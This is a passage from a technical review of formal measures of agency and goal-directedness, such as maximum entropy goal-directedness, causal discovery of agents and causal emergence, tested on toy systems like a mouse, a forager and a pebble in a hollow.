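MacDermott and colleagues start with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. The modeller picks a decision variable, here the mouse's move, and a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The modeller then predicts how a mouse with this goal would behave. To include imperfect agents, they make a prediction for each level of expected utility that a mouse could achieve. Each prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves that level, because this assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does.

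For a single decision d in situation s, these behaviours have the form

p_β(d|s) = e^(β E[U|d,s]) / Σ_d′ e^(β E[U|d′,s])

The number β sets the competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and at higher values it increasingly prefers the better option. If the mouse has n options, then

MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ p_β(d|s) − log₂(1/n)]

For several decisions, we add the terms up. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is the natural logarithm of 2, since this gives the two moves weights of 2 and 1/2, and 2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8. The average log-probability is −0.72 bits, compared with −1 bit for a random guess, so MEG is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 1 bit. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures are 0.19 and 0.69.)

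They prove several properties:

- The score doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of utility, because β adjusts to compensate.
- It is 0 for random behaviour and reaches its maximum, the sum of log₂ n over all decisions, when the behaviour is the only optimal one.
- It is 0 for any goal that the decisions can't affect.

The first property also holds when utility is multiplied by a negative number, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 1 bit too. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They add that one could make the score negative whenever the system does worse than random.

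If we don't know the goal, we can choose a target variable and take the highest score over all utility functions of that variable. By a theorem, means score at least as high as ends. If the mouse's moves affect the cheese only through its position, the mouse is at least as goal-directed towards its position as towards the cheese. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal in the mouse's more immediate effects, but a high score doesn't show whether the mouse is ultimately after the position or the cheese.

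The weathervane scores as high as the perfect mouse. The wind is equally likely to come from either side, the vane always turns to face it, and the target is whether the two line up. This is the mouse's model with different labels, so MEG is 1 bit. The stone also scores 1 bit if we treat which face is up next as a decision and keeping the same face up as the target.

To score the toy forager, we have to put its walk back into the model, with the site it visits as the decision and its survival as the target. A forager that always visits the remembered site scores 1 bit whether its memory is perfect or right only 51% of the time, because going there is the only optimal choice in both cases. At exactly 50% the score drops to 0, because the choice of site no longer affects its chances of survival. MEG therefore rises gradually with how consistently a system acts on what it knows, but not with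 how much it knows.

#### Experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. The top row between the corners is a cliff, and at each step wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The agent gets +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. For the unknown-goal version, they used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour.

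In one experiment, the agent followed the optimal policy except for random moves at a rate ε. The scores below are in natural-log units, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

| ε | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall as the agent gets more random, as they should. But an optimal agent scored 37.8 for the same known goal, so moving at random one time in ten seems to remove about 94% of the score. The likely reason is that the model assigns a lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones, whereas these agents move at random just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. The measure therefore depends on the kind of mistakes an agent makes as well as how often it makes them.

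In the other experiment, the agents were optimal and the goal was 1, 2, 3 or 4 squares long. MacDermott and colleagues say the known-goal score falls as the task gets easier, because more policies then do well by accident. The score fell from 37.8 with one square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, but rose slightly to 18.9 with four. The unknown-goal score stayed between 32 and 36. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained their behaviour better than the official one.

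MacDermott and colleagues describe the measure's limits. Calculating it requires running other policies in the environment, which may be too slow for large problems. The score also depends heavily on the choice of target. Any deterministic system has the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own outputs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different situations.

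### Objections to measuring goal-directedness

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They begin with three awkward variants of the mouse example. In the first, there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. In the second, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They conclude that, unless we qualify the definition, any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

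The definition seems to handle these cases. If every choice leads to the same expected utility, the only prediction it allows is a random guess, and the score is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the proof about goals that a system can't affect may cover the stone, but object that 0 is also the highest score available there, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. That is true, but only because none of the behaviours is goal-directed at all. The examples better support the objection that MEG can't distinguish wanting something from being able to get it, since a mouse that would do anything for cheese scores 0 if it has no way of reaching any.

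Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. If these always occur together, the corresponding utility functions give the same score, and further observation in the same maze won't separate them. We could test one distinction by putting the mouse in a maze with yellow soap, but there are always others to test. MacDermott and colleagues partly concede this when they describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

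Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If the two compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away might be bluffing or might just have a poor sense of smell. A model with one agent in an otherwise passive environment can't represent this, but game theory can, though they note that the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

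One could instead look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard tried this by training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. The result is weak evidence for that. A network's weights determine its behaviour, so if networks trained on the two tasks behave differently, their weights must differ in a way the classifier failed to find.

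They recommend simulating agents in realistic settings and observing their behaviour over time, without first defining their goals. They also accept that existing measures could be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions. This leaves less disagreement than the title suggests, since Dennett's standard was always how well a description works.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

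Testing the examples of the rock in the pipe and the yellow soap requires experiments that change the world. Kenton and colleagues use such changes to define an agent as a system that would choose differently if its actions had different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) has since adopted a version of this definition for "functional agency".

Their example also uses a mouse, which stands in the middle of three squares and decides to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) matches its decision with probability p = 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese. The causal arrows run D → X → U.

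These arrows would look the same if D were a coin toss. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a mechanism variable for each of the three, which records how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism of U is the cheese's distribution q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. Adding these to the diagram gives a mechanised causal graph. The experimenter changes p and q and sees whether the decision rule responds:

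| p | q | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

The mouse has to know about each change. One way to ensure this is to repeat the game many times under the new conditions and record the mouse's behaviour once it has finished learning. The discovery algorithm then proceeds as follows:

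1. Change one variable at a time while holding all but one of the others fixed, and draw an arrow wherever the remaining variable responds. Changing p or q changes the mouse's decision rule, so arrows run from both mechanisms to the rule.
2. Test whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake. Make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, then change p again. The mouse no longer responds, so its position was only a means.
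3. Test the cheese in the same way. Nothing in the model lies downstream of U, so there is nothing to cut off, and the response to q remains.
4. Check that the mouse responds to q because of what its decision brings about. Make its position independent of its decision, then change q. The mouse has no reason to respond, and it doesn't.
5. The arrow from q has passed both checks, so label it terminal. A variable whose mechanism receives a terminal arrow is a decision, and one whose mechanism sends out a terminal arrow is a utility.

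The algorithm therefore identifies D as the decision and U as what the mouse wants, without anyone labelling them in advance. It also separates means from ends, which MEG can't do. If a coin toss replaced the mouse, the outcome wouldn't depend on p or q, so the algorithm would find no agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- If we link every decision to the utilities of the same agent that it affects, each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
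- Agents respond optimally to every change.
- An agent that is indifferent between several best rules always picks the same one.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way.

The first fails in some ordinary cases. The algorithm merges a person and a robot into one agent if they share a utility, and it can miss an agent whose decision affects another agent's utility but not its own. The second is very demanding for real animals, although an experimenter can notice that a mouse has changed sides even if the mouse doesn't behave perfectly.

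The theorem shows that these experiments will find decisions if adaptation is what distinguishes them. It can't show that adaptation is the right standard, because the fourth assumption already guarantees that anything that adapts in the relevant way is an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that the line between mechanisms and ordinary variables is arbitrary. In their version of the mouse example, the mouse sees where the cheese is before it moves. The algorithm finds an agent if the modeller calls the cheese's location a mechanism, but not if the modeller calls it an ordinary variable, although the causes and effects are the same. They also object that the algorithm gives only a yes-or-no answer. But they acknowledge that testing a system under changed conditions could distinguish its true goals from ones that merely fit its usual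 behaviour, and they leave combining this with MEG to future work.

Mechanisms are even harder to distinguish from ordinary variables in a transition model, because a mouse's decision rule is part of its state, as with the rewired brain. The table has no labels marking the rule as a mechanism and the mouse's position as an ordinary variable.

### Counting the process that made the system

If we rewire a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by itself it isn't an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues also count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because it would produce a different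 policy in a different environment. They generally don't count the finished policy as one, because it usually stays the same when the environment changes.

They regard this as an insight, because simple systems often get their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But it is awkward for anyone who wants to know what a finished system will do, because a frozen policy can fail the test on its own and still pursue a goal very effectively. A policy that can learn from what it observes while running could still pass on its own. Biehl and Virgo ignore how the machine was created and examine only the machine as it is.

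The test doesn't give the intuitive answer for the toy systems, whether or not we include their histories. If we leave the histories out, all six systems fail. For example, if we change the world so that the remembered site kills the forager, it stays there and dies. If we include the forager's evolution and learning, it passes, because a different world would have produced foragers that avoid such sites. But if we include the weathervane's history, it passes too, because its maker would have mounted it differently if people had wanted it to point away from the wind.

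Including the maker at least explains why a weathervane seems to have a purpose and a stone doesn't. The pebble in its hollow is harder to exclude. A flood carries away the pebbles outside the hollows and leaves the rest. If floods scoured out the hollows and spared the open bed, the remaining pebbles would be there instead. If we count the flood as the process that produced it, the arrangement depends on what happens to pebbles in each place, much as foragers depend on what happened to their ancestors. Unlike natural selection, the flood involves no copying or inheritance, but the adaptation test requires neither.

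## Whether these measures separate agents from non-agents

The table compares four of the measures on all six toy systems. For the value of information, it uses the version that measures viability by negative entropy and has a single dead state.

| System | Preservation score | Self-prediction (bits) | Non-trivial closure (bits) | Value of information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
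| Weathervane | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity switch | 1/2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Imprint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forager | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pebble in a hollow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the forager is the only agent, any other system that matches its score on a measure is a false positive. The preservation score and self-prediction each give three false positives: the stone, the imprint and the pebble. Non-trivial closure gives two, the imprint and the pebble, and the value of information gives only the pebble.

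The value of information does best here, but six hand-made systems are little evidence, and small changes to them can reverse the ranking. For example, adding the hunger clock lowers the forager's value of information to −0.5 bits, below the stone's. Measuring viability by the chance of survival avoids this reversal, because the forager and the pebble then score 0.5 with or without the clock and the other four systems score 0. But the pebble still ties with the forager, as it does under complete local integration and optimisation power.

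### Same table, same score

There is a general reason for this tie. The argument is this reference's own. Suppose an agency measure m takes a transition table T, a starting distribution p and a division of the variables into system and environment, and returns a number. The forager and the pebble have the same T, the same p and the same division, apart from the names of the states. The measure therefore has the same input both times, and

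m(forager) = m(pebble)

This holds for every measure of this kind, including any not yet proposed. Watching the system for longer doesn't help, because T and p already fix the probability of every trajectory. Scrambling the states or intervening on them in other ways doesn't help either, because T also fixes the effects of those interventions.

The same problem can arise with any abstraction, because many detailed worlds can produce the same coarse table. No measure calculated from coarse tables can separate agents from non-agents if even one agent shares its table with a non-agent, as the forager does with the pebble.

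The tie between the forager and the pebble shows that this description is too coarse, because the table leaves out the forager's walk to the food. A more detailed table might still separate the two. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* holds that we should describe two systems with the same informational properties in the same terms, whatever they are made of, though it adds that this doesn't give them the same moral status. That principle is reasonable for complete descriptions. If the table contained everything relevant, we would have to accept the tie and call both systems agents or neither.

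### Moving the food, poisoning it and adding a history

To break the tie, we have to add something to the model, such as the forager's sense of smell and its walk. Suppose the food has a 1/4 chance of moving to the other site before each meal. A forager that follows the smell always survives. If the hollow moves in the same way, the pebble stays where it is and has only about a 6% chance of surviving ten such steps.

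We can't run this test on the original table. The food never moves there, and if we intervene to move it, the forager dies just as the pebble washes away. The test needs new variables for sensing and walking, and a rule for how the food moves.

A ball in a groove also passes. When the groove moves, the ball rolls to the new lowest point. If E is the location of the food or groove after its latest move, the forager and the ball both follow the rule S′ = E, which is also the weathervane's rule. The more detailed model distinguishes the forager from the pebble, but it makes the forager indistinguishable from the ball and the weathervane, which are also non-agents.

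It also reverses the value of information. Suppose the forager and the pebble both start in the right place, and we measure viability as the chance of surviving one step. Scrambling the start lowers the pebble's chance of survival from 3/4 to 1/2 but doesn't change the forager's, because the forager can smell its way to the food. The pebble therefore scores 0.25 and the forager 0.

A real forager turns its food into the nose and muscles that find the next meal, whereas rolling into a groove doesn't repair a ball. López-Díaz and Gershenson emphasise this kind of difference, observing that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have the same sort of statistical steady-state description. We therefore have to ask whether a system regenerates its own organisation and would otherwise fall apart. This seems the best reason for counting the forager, and not the ball, as an agent. A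 sufficiently detailed table would include self-repair, but a measure would still need a way to recognise it.

We can also change the consequences of the forager's behaviour, as in the adaptation test. Suppose the food at the usual site becomes poisonous and the food at the other site is safe. A forager that can learn falls ill, recovers and goes to the other site from then on. The ball keeps rolling into the groove even if the groove fills with acid. The toy forager also fails the test, because its memory can't change.

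This test needs a second transition rule for the poisoned world, a forager that can learn, and a way for the forager to find out about the poison. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* quotes a definition that explicitly includes the last requirement, since it covers systems that would adapt "if they were aware" that their decisions had different effects. No forager could adapt to a tasteless poison that killed it at once, so failing the test can be weak evidence against agency.

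Passing one test can be weak evidence for agency. If the acid ate away one side of the ball, the lopsided ball might roll into a safe groove next time. We could guard against such accidents by trying many different changes. If a system has two options and its choices are unrelated to their consequences, it will respond correctly to ten unrelated changes only about once in 1,024 attempts. The experimenter still has to decide which changes a forager could reasonably be expected to cope with.

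We could also include the system's history. Foragers go to food because ancestors that did so survived, and the pebble has no such ancestry. Horibe and Suzuki (2025) use history in this way in *Agency at the Interface*. One of their examples is *E. coli*, which switches off genes for respiration when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. When experimenters reversed the relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. In another example, a line of fruit flies kept in darkness for 1,400 generations developed mutations that disabled genes for light receptors.

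In both examples, the population changed over many generations, so the evidence for adaptation is about the lineage, not any single bacterium or fly. To use this evidence, we need a model of how the system came about and a rule for which kinds of history count. Natural selection presumably counts, but it is less clear whether design or the flood that sorts pebbles into hollows does.

History also can't improve a prediction once we know the complete state, so a forager that came together by accident would behave exactly like an evolved one in the same state and surroundings. History is therefore relevant if we use the concept of agency to explain why a system is the way it is, but if we use it to predict what the system will do next, history helps only when we don't know the complete state.

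### Whether agency depends on the description

Each way of breaking the tie requires the modeller to make more choices. Abel and colleagues argue that such choices are unavoidable and that agency exists only relative to them. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, treat adaptation as a separate condition, and argue that each of the resulting four requires an arbitrary commitment:

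| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Which parts belong to the system | A person holding a stick, with or without the stick |
| Source of action | Which variables to include in the causal model | A causal test that finds an agent with one set of variables but not with another |
| Goal | Which goals are meaningful | A rock whose "goal" is to roll downhill |
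| Adaptation | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed policy that acts differently in different situations but always the same way in the same situation |

Together, the four commitments are called a reference frame. For example, a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, and a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to be the source of its fall, but a causal model meant to confirm this depends on someone's choice of variables.

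The argument shows that measuring agency requires some choices, but it gives weaker support to the claim that those choices are arbitrary. Abel and colleagues claim only that some causal models give different verdicts under different plausible choices, and that many systems count as adaptive in one frame but not in another, so other systems might get the same verdict in every plausible frame. They also acknowledge that the boundary may be a special case, since drawing a different one may just mean asking about a different system.

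Their argument about goals relies partly on a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer goals from behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero to a system, every behaviour is optimal, so this goal is consistent with anything the system does and predicts nothing. Preferring a goal that makes successful predictions is a commitment, but scientists make the same one whenever they choose between explanations. Experiments such as poisoning the food can then rule out many of the remaining goals.

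Frame-dependence is also less of a problem in physics than it might sound. A car's speed depends on who is measuring it, but physicists have rules for converting one observer's measurement into another's, and in everyday conditions all observers agree on how fast two cars are approaching each other. Nobody has found comparable rules for agency. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of reference frames and a formal proof to future work.

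The same-table argument gives them some support, since the forager and the pebble are identical in the coarse table and different in the detailed one. But we can calculate the coarse table from a sufficiently detailed one, and not the reverse, so we should trust the detailed table on whether the forager and the pebble differ.

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, goes further towards treating agency as a modelling strategy. Slime moulds are single-celled organisms that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. According to Hallgren, a control theorist would see minimal agency in this, a developmental biologist would see clear goal-directed behaviour, a cognitive scientist would probably deny that it was agency, and a computer scientist would see a physical process carrying out an optimisation algorithm.

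Hallgren gives the control theorist's model as an equation for the density ρᵢ of living material in each tube of the mould:

dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

The first term moves the density towards a set point ρᵢ*, and the second evens it out between connected tubes. The same equation could describe a row of rooms with thermostats and thin walls, where ρ is the temperature. A measure calculated from this equation alone would therefore give the mould and the rooms the same score.

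But some of the disagreement between the fields is about facts. Hallgren says the control theorist's model predicts no learning from one trial to the next, while the biologist's predicts adaptive responses to new kinds of disturbance. Experiments can test both predictions. Once the researchers agreed on what the mould could do, they might still disagree about whether to call it an agent, but much less would depend on the answer.

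### Coarse-graining by the system itself

Horibe and Suzuki try to reduce the role of the observer by looking for a coarse-graining that the system itself carries out. For example, a cell could contain an astronomical number of different molecular species, but its signalling reactions respond to only some of the differences between them, so these reactions determine which molecules count as the same.

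The resulting coarse variables must also constrain the parts beneath them, which Horibe and Suzuki call downward causation. This requires no new physical force. A membrane, for example, limits which molecules can meet and react without changing the laws of chemistry. A system is an agent if it has both halves of this loop and generates its constraints itself instead of getting them from a designer.

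They apply these conditions to a range of systems:

| System | Coarse-grains internally? | Downward causation? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | no | no | Not an agent |
| Variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data | yes | no | Not an agent |
| Watt governor, whose spinning weights regulate a steam engine | no | yes | Not an agent |
| Braitenberg vehicle, a simple robot with sensors wired to its motors | no | no | Not an agent |
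| Large language model | yes | yes | Not an agent, because its objective comes from outside |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | Minimal agent |
| Human | yes | yes | Agent in the fullest sense |

We can define internal coarse-graining precisely in a transition model without relying on an observer's interests. Perceptions, as Biehl and Polani define them, are groups of environment states, and the table determines them once we choose a boundary. But the weathervane also has perceptions in this sense, since it responds in the same way to all weather with the same wind direction.

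The line between the autoencoder and the governor is also unclear. Horibe and Suzuki say that the governor works by direct physical coupling and doesn't compress information. But its arms stay at the same angle across an enormous number of molecular arrangements of the engine, which looks like compression. The verdict on language models depends on where their objectives came from, so it has the same problem as any appeal to history.

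Horibe and Suzuki also describe two gaps that characterise agents. The internal gap is the difference between the state a system anticipates and the state that occurs. For example, a bacterium swimming towards sugar turns back when the sugar becomes concentrated enough to harm it. The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of them. We would detect it by changing the environment and seeing whether the system reorganises itself in a way that no fixed model captures.

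In a transition model with complete states, however, the table is itself a fixed model that captures every reorganisation. The test would therefore show no external gap in any system, including a bacterium. Horibe and Suzuki accept that an observer could in theory have a complete description, but say the gap concerns how a system is organised and is more than a prediction error. This protects the account from the objection but leaves it without a number we could calculate. They acknowledge that the information measures they discuss are still external evaluations.

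### Choosing the scale by causal emergence

A mathematical rule could also choose the scale instead of the observer. The best-known candidate comes from the theory of causal emergence, which Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi introduced in 2013. Hoel (2025) explains the motivation in *Causal Emergence 2.0* with the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The positions of all the particles in the room would be enough to predict the reading, but many other arrangements would have produced the same one. The room's temperature is therefore a better account of what caused the reading.

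The original theory measures this with effective information. We set the system to each of its possible states with equal probability, run it for one step, and calculate the mutual information between the starting state and the result. With W for the state of the whole model,

EI = I(W;W′), with every state of W equally likely

We then do the same for each possible coarse-graining and choose the one with the highest score. If that score is higher than the detailed model's, there is causal emergence.

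In an example from *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), seven of a system's eight states lead at random to one another and the eighth leads only to itself. Effective information is about 0.54 bits for the eight states. Merging the seven into one state raises it to 1 bit, because the randomness among them no longer matters and each of the two remaining states always leads to itself.

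The rule gives a strange result for the toy forager. The forager and its environment have six joint states, with an effective information of about 1.92 bits. In two of these, the doomed states, the forager is alive but remembers the wrong site. Merging each doomed state with the dead state it leads to gives four states and an effective information of 2 bits, the highest of any coarse-graining. Each of the four states leads only to itself, so nothing changes at the chosen scale. The forager can't die in this model, because a forager with the wrong memory already counts as dead. If we ignore the division into system and environment, the table is the same as the imprint's.

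The rule can also choose a coarse-graining that doesn't follow its own rule. Suppose an animal is well fed, hungry or dead:

| Now | Well fed next | Hungry next | Dead next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well fed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hungry | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Merging "well fed" and "hungry" into "alive" raises effective information from 0.793 to 0.855 bits, more than any other merger. But only a hungry animal can die at the next step, so the merged state omits information needed to predict death. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes that the quantity maximised in the original theory doesn't account for such defects, and that critics have objected to this. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, also reports calls for consistent constraints on which coarse-grainings to allow.

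Critics also question the use of equal probabilities. According to the survey, there is no empirical reason to prefer them to any other distribution. The toy forager, for instance, never starts with the wrong memory. With its real starting distribution, the mutual information is 1 bit at both scales, so the four-state model has no advantage. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) acknowledges that mutual information calculated from observed behaviour isn't higher at a coarser scale, a criticism Scott Aaronson had also made. But it reports that many other measures of causation show causal emergence under several choices of distribution. The effect is therefore not limited to effective information, although this doesn't establish that the favoured scale is the right one for finding agents.

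Hoel has since revised the theory so that it no longer chooses one best scale. For a model with n states, the new version scores each scale by

EI / log₂ n

and credits each merger with the increase it brings. The forager's six-state model scores 0.74. Merging one doomed state with its dead state raises this to 0.83, and merging the other raises it to 1. Hoel also discards coarse-grainings that don't match the underlying dynamics, which should exclude the merger of the fed and hungry animals. But the forager's four-state model matches the dynamics exactly, so it still gets the highest possible score. The revised theory also still uses equal probabilities.

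An unsigned working draft, *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), proposes using the original rule to find agents. The procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate effective information for different coarse-grainings and choose the highest.
2. At that scale, find the simplest network of interacting parts that reproduces the transition table.
3. Treat clusters with strong internal connections and weak external ones as the agents.

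The draft argues that this works for systems under selection, because selection favours systems that control their own futures, and these have both high effective information and clear boundaries. It reports no experiments. The toy forager, which is meant to represent an evolved animal, suggests a problem. At the scale with the highest effective information, the food's location and the forager's condition no longer affect each other, so a network has no interaction to represent. The stone, meanwhile, has complete control over its own future.

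Even a rule that avoided these problems might only identify the most useful description. The survey reports the philosopher Dewhurst's argument that causal emergence concerns how we explain a system and doesn't show that the coarse level has new causal powers. Such a description would be enough for someone who, like Dennett, thinks agency is a matter of useful prediction, but not for someone who wants to find agents that exist independently of any description.

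### Published comparisons

No published study appears to test several of these measures on one set of systems labelled in advance as agents and non-agents. Without such a study, we can't estimate how often each measure produces false positives outside toy examples.

Albantakis compared the widest range of measures, using small neural networks evolved to follow a path marked with symbols for left and right turns. In the easiest version of the task, the symbols always had the same meaning. In two harder versions, their meanings changed between trials, so inferring and storing the current meanings could improve a network's performance. Albantakis compared the measures on the 97 of 150 evolved networks that completed every path.

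The results often disagreed. A version of Bertschinger and colleagues' autonomy measure was close to 0 for the easy task and about 1 bit for the harder ones, but it hardly varied between networks evolved for the same task. It therefore seems to reflect how much memory the task requires more than how a particular network works. Self-prediction had a correlation of 0.99 with the entropy of the network's states, so it mainly measured how varied a network's activity was. Integrated information was 0 for networks without loops between their units, although some of these also completed the paths.

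Another measure estimated how far a network's internal units, rather than its sensors, caused its movements. It varied widely between networks and didn't correlate with the other proposed measures of autonomy. This is good evidence that the measures capture different things, but it doesn't show which of them detects agency, because all 97 systems were agents by design. The software that accompanies the study works with transition tables in which the sensors, motors and internal units are marked, so someone could run the same comparison on a thermostat.

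*Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* also calculated autonomy and non-trivial closure for artificial agents in several environments. The paper reports that the autonomy measures matched an intuitive understanding of autonomy. This agreement is encouraging, but an intuitive ranking of agents doesn't show where non-agents would rank.

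*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* does include non-agents. Its simulated system moves around a ring, suffers damage and has a limited budget for moving and repairing itself. The paper counts it as an agent if it meets three conditions:

- There are states from which it can always stay safe with actions it can afford.
- A coarse description of it is stable. To check this, we find the most likely coarse state after a fixed time, then repeat the calculation from there. If the second result matches the first, the description is stable.
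- It has positive empowerment, counting only the actions it can afford.

The coarse description was stable for every starting state when the system could repair itself and unstable for every starting state when it could not. Movement may explain part of this difference, because the coarse description includes the system's position. The version without repair moved right at every step, while the other version stopped to repair any damage. In a separate comparison, removing repair left no states from which staying safe could be guaranteed.

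The two non-agent examples test only empowerment. One changes over time but has just one action, so its empowerment is 0. In the other, an external schedule determines what happens next. Its empowerment is 0 if the modeller treats the schedule as part of the environment, but 1 bit if the modeller mistakes the schedule for the system's action, and the calculation can't reveal that mistake.
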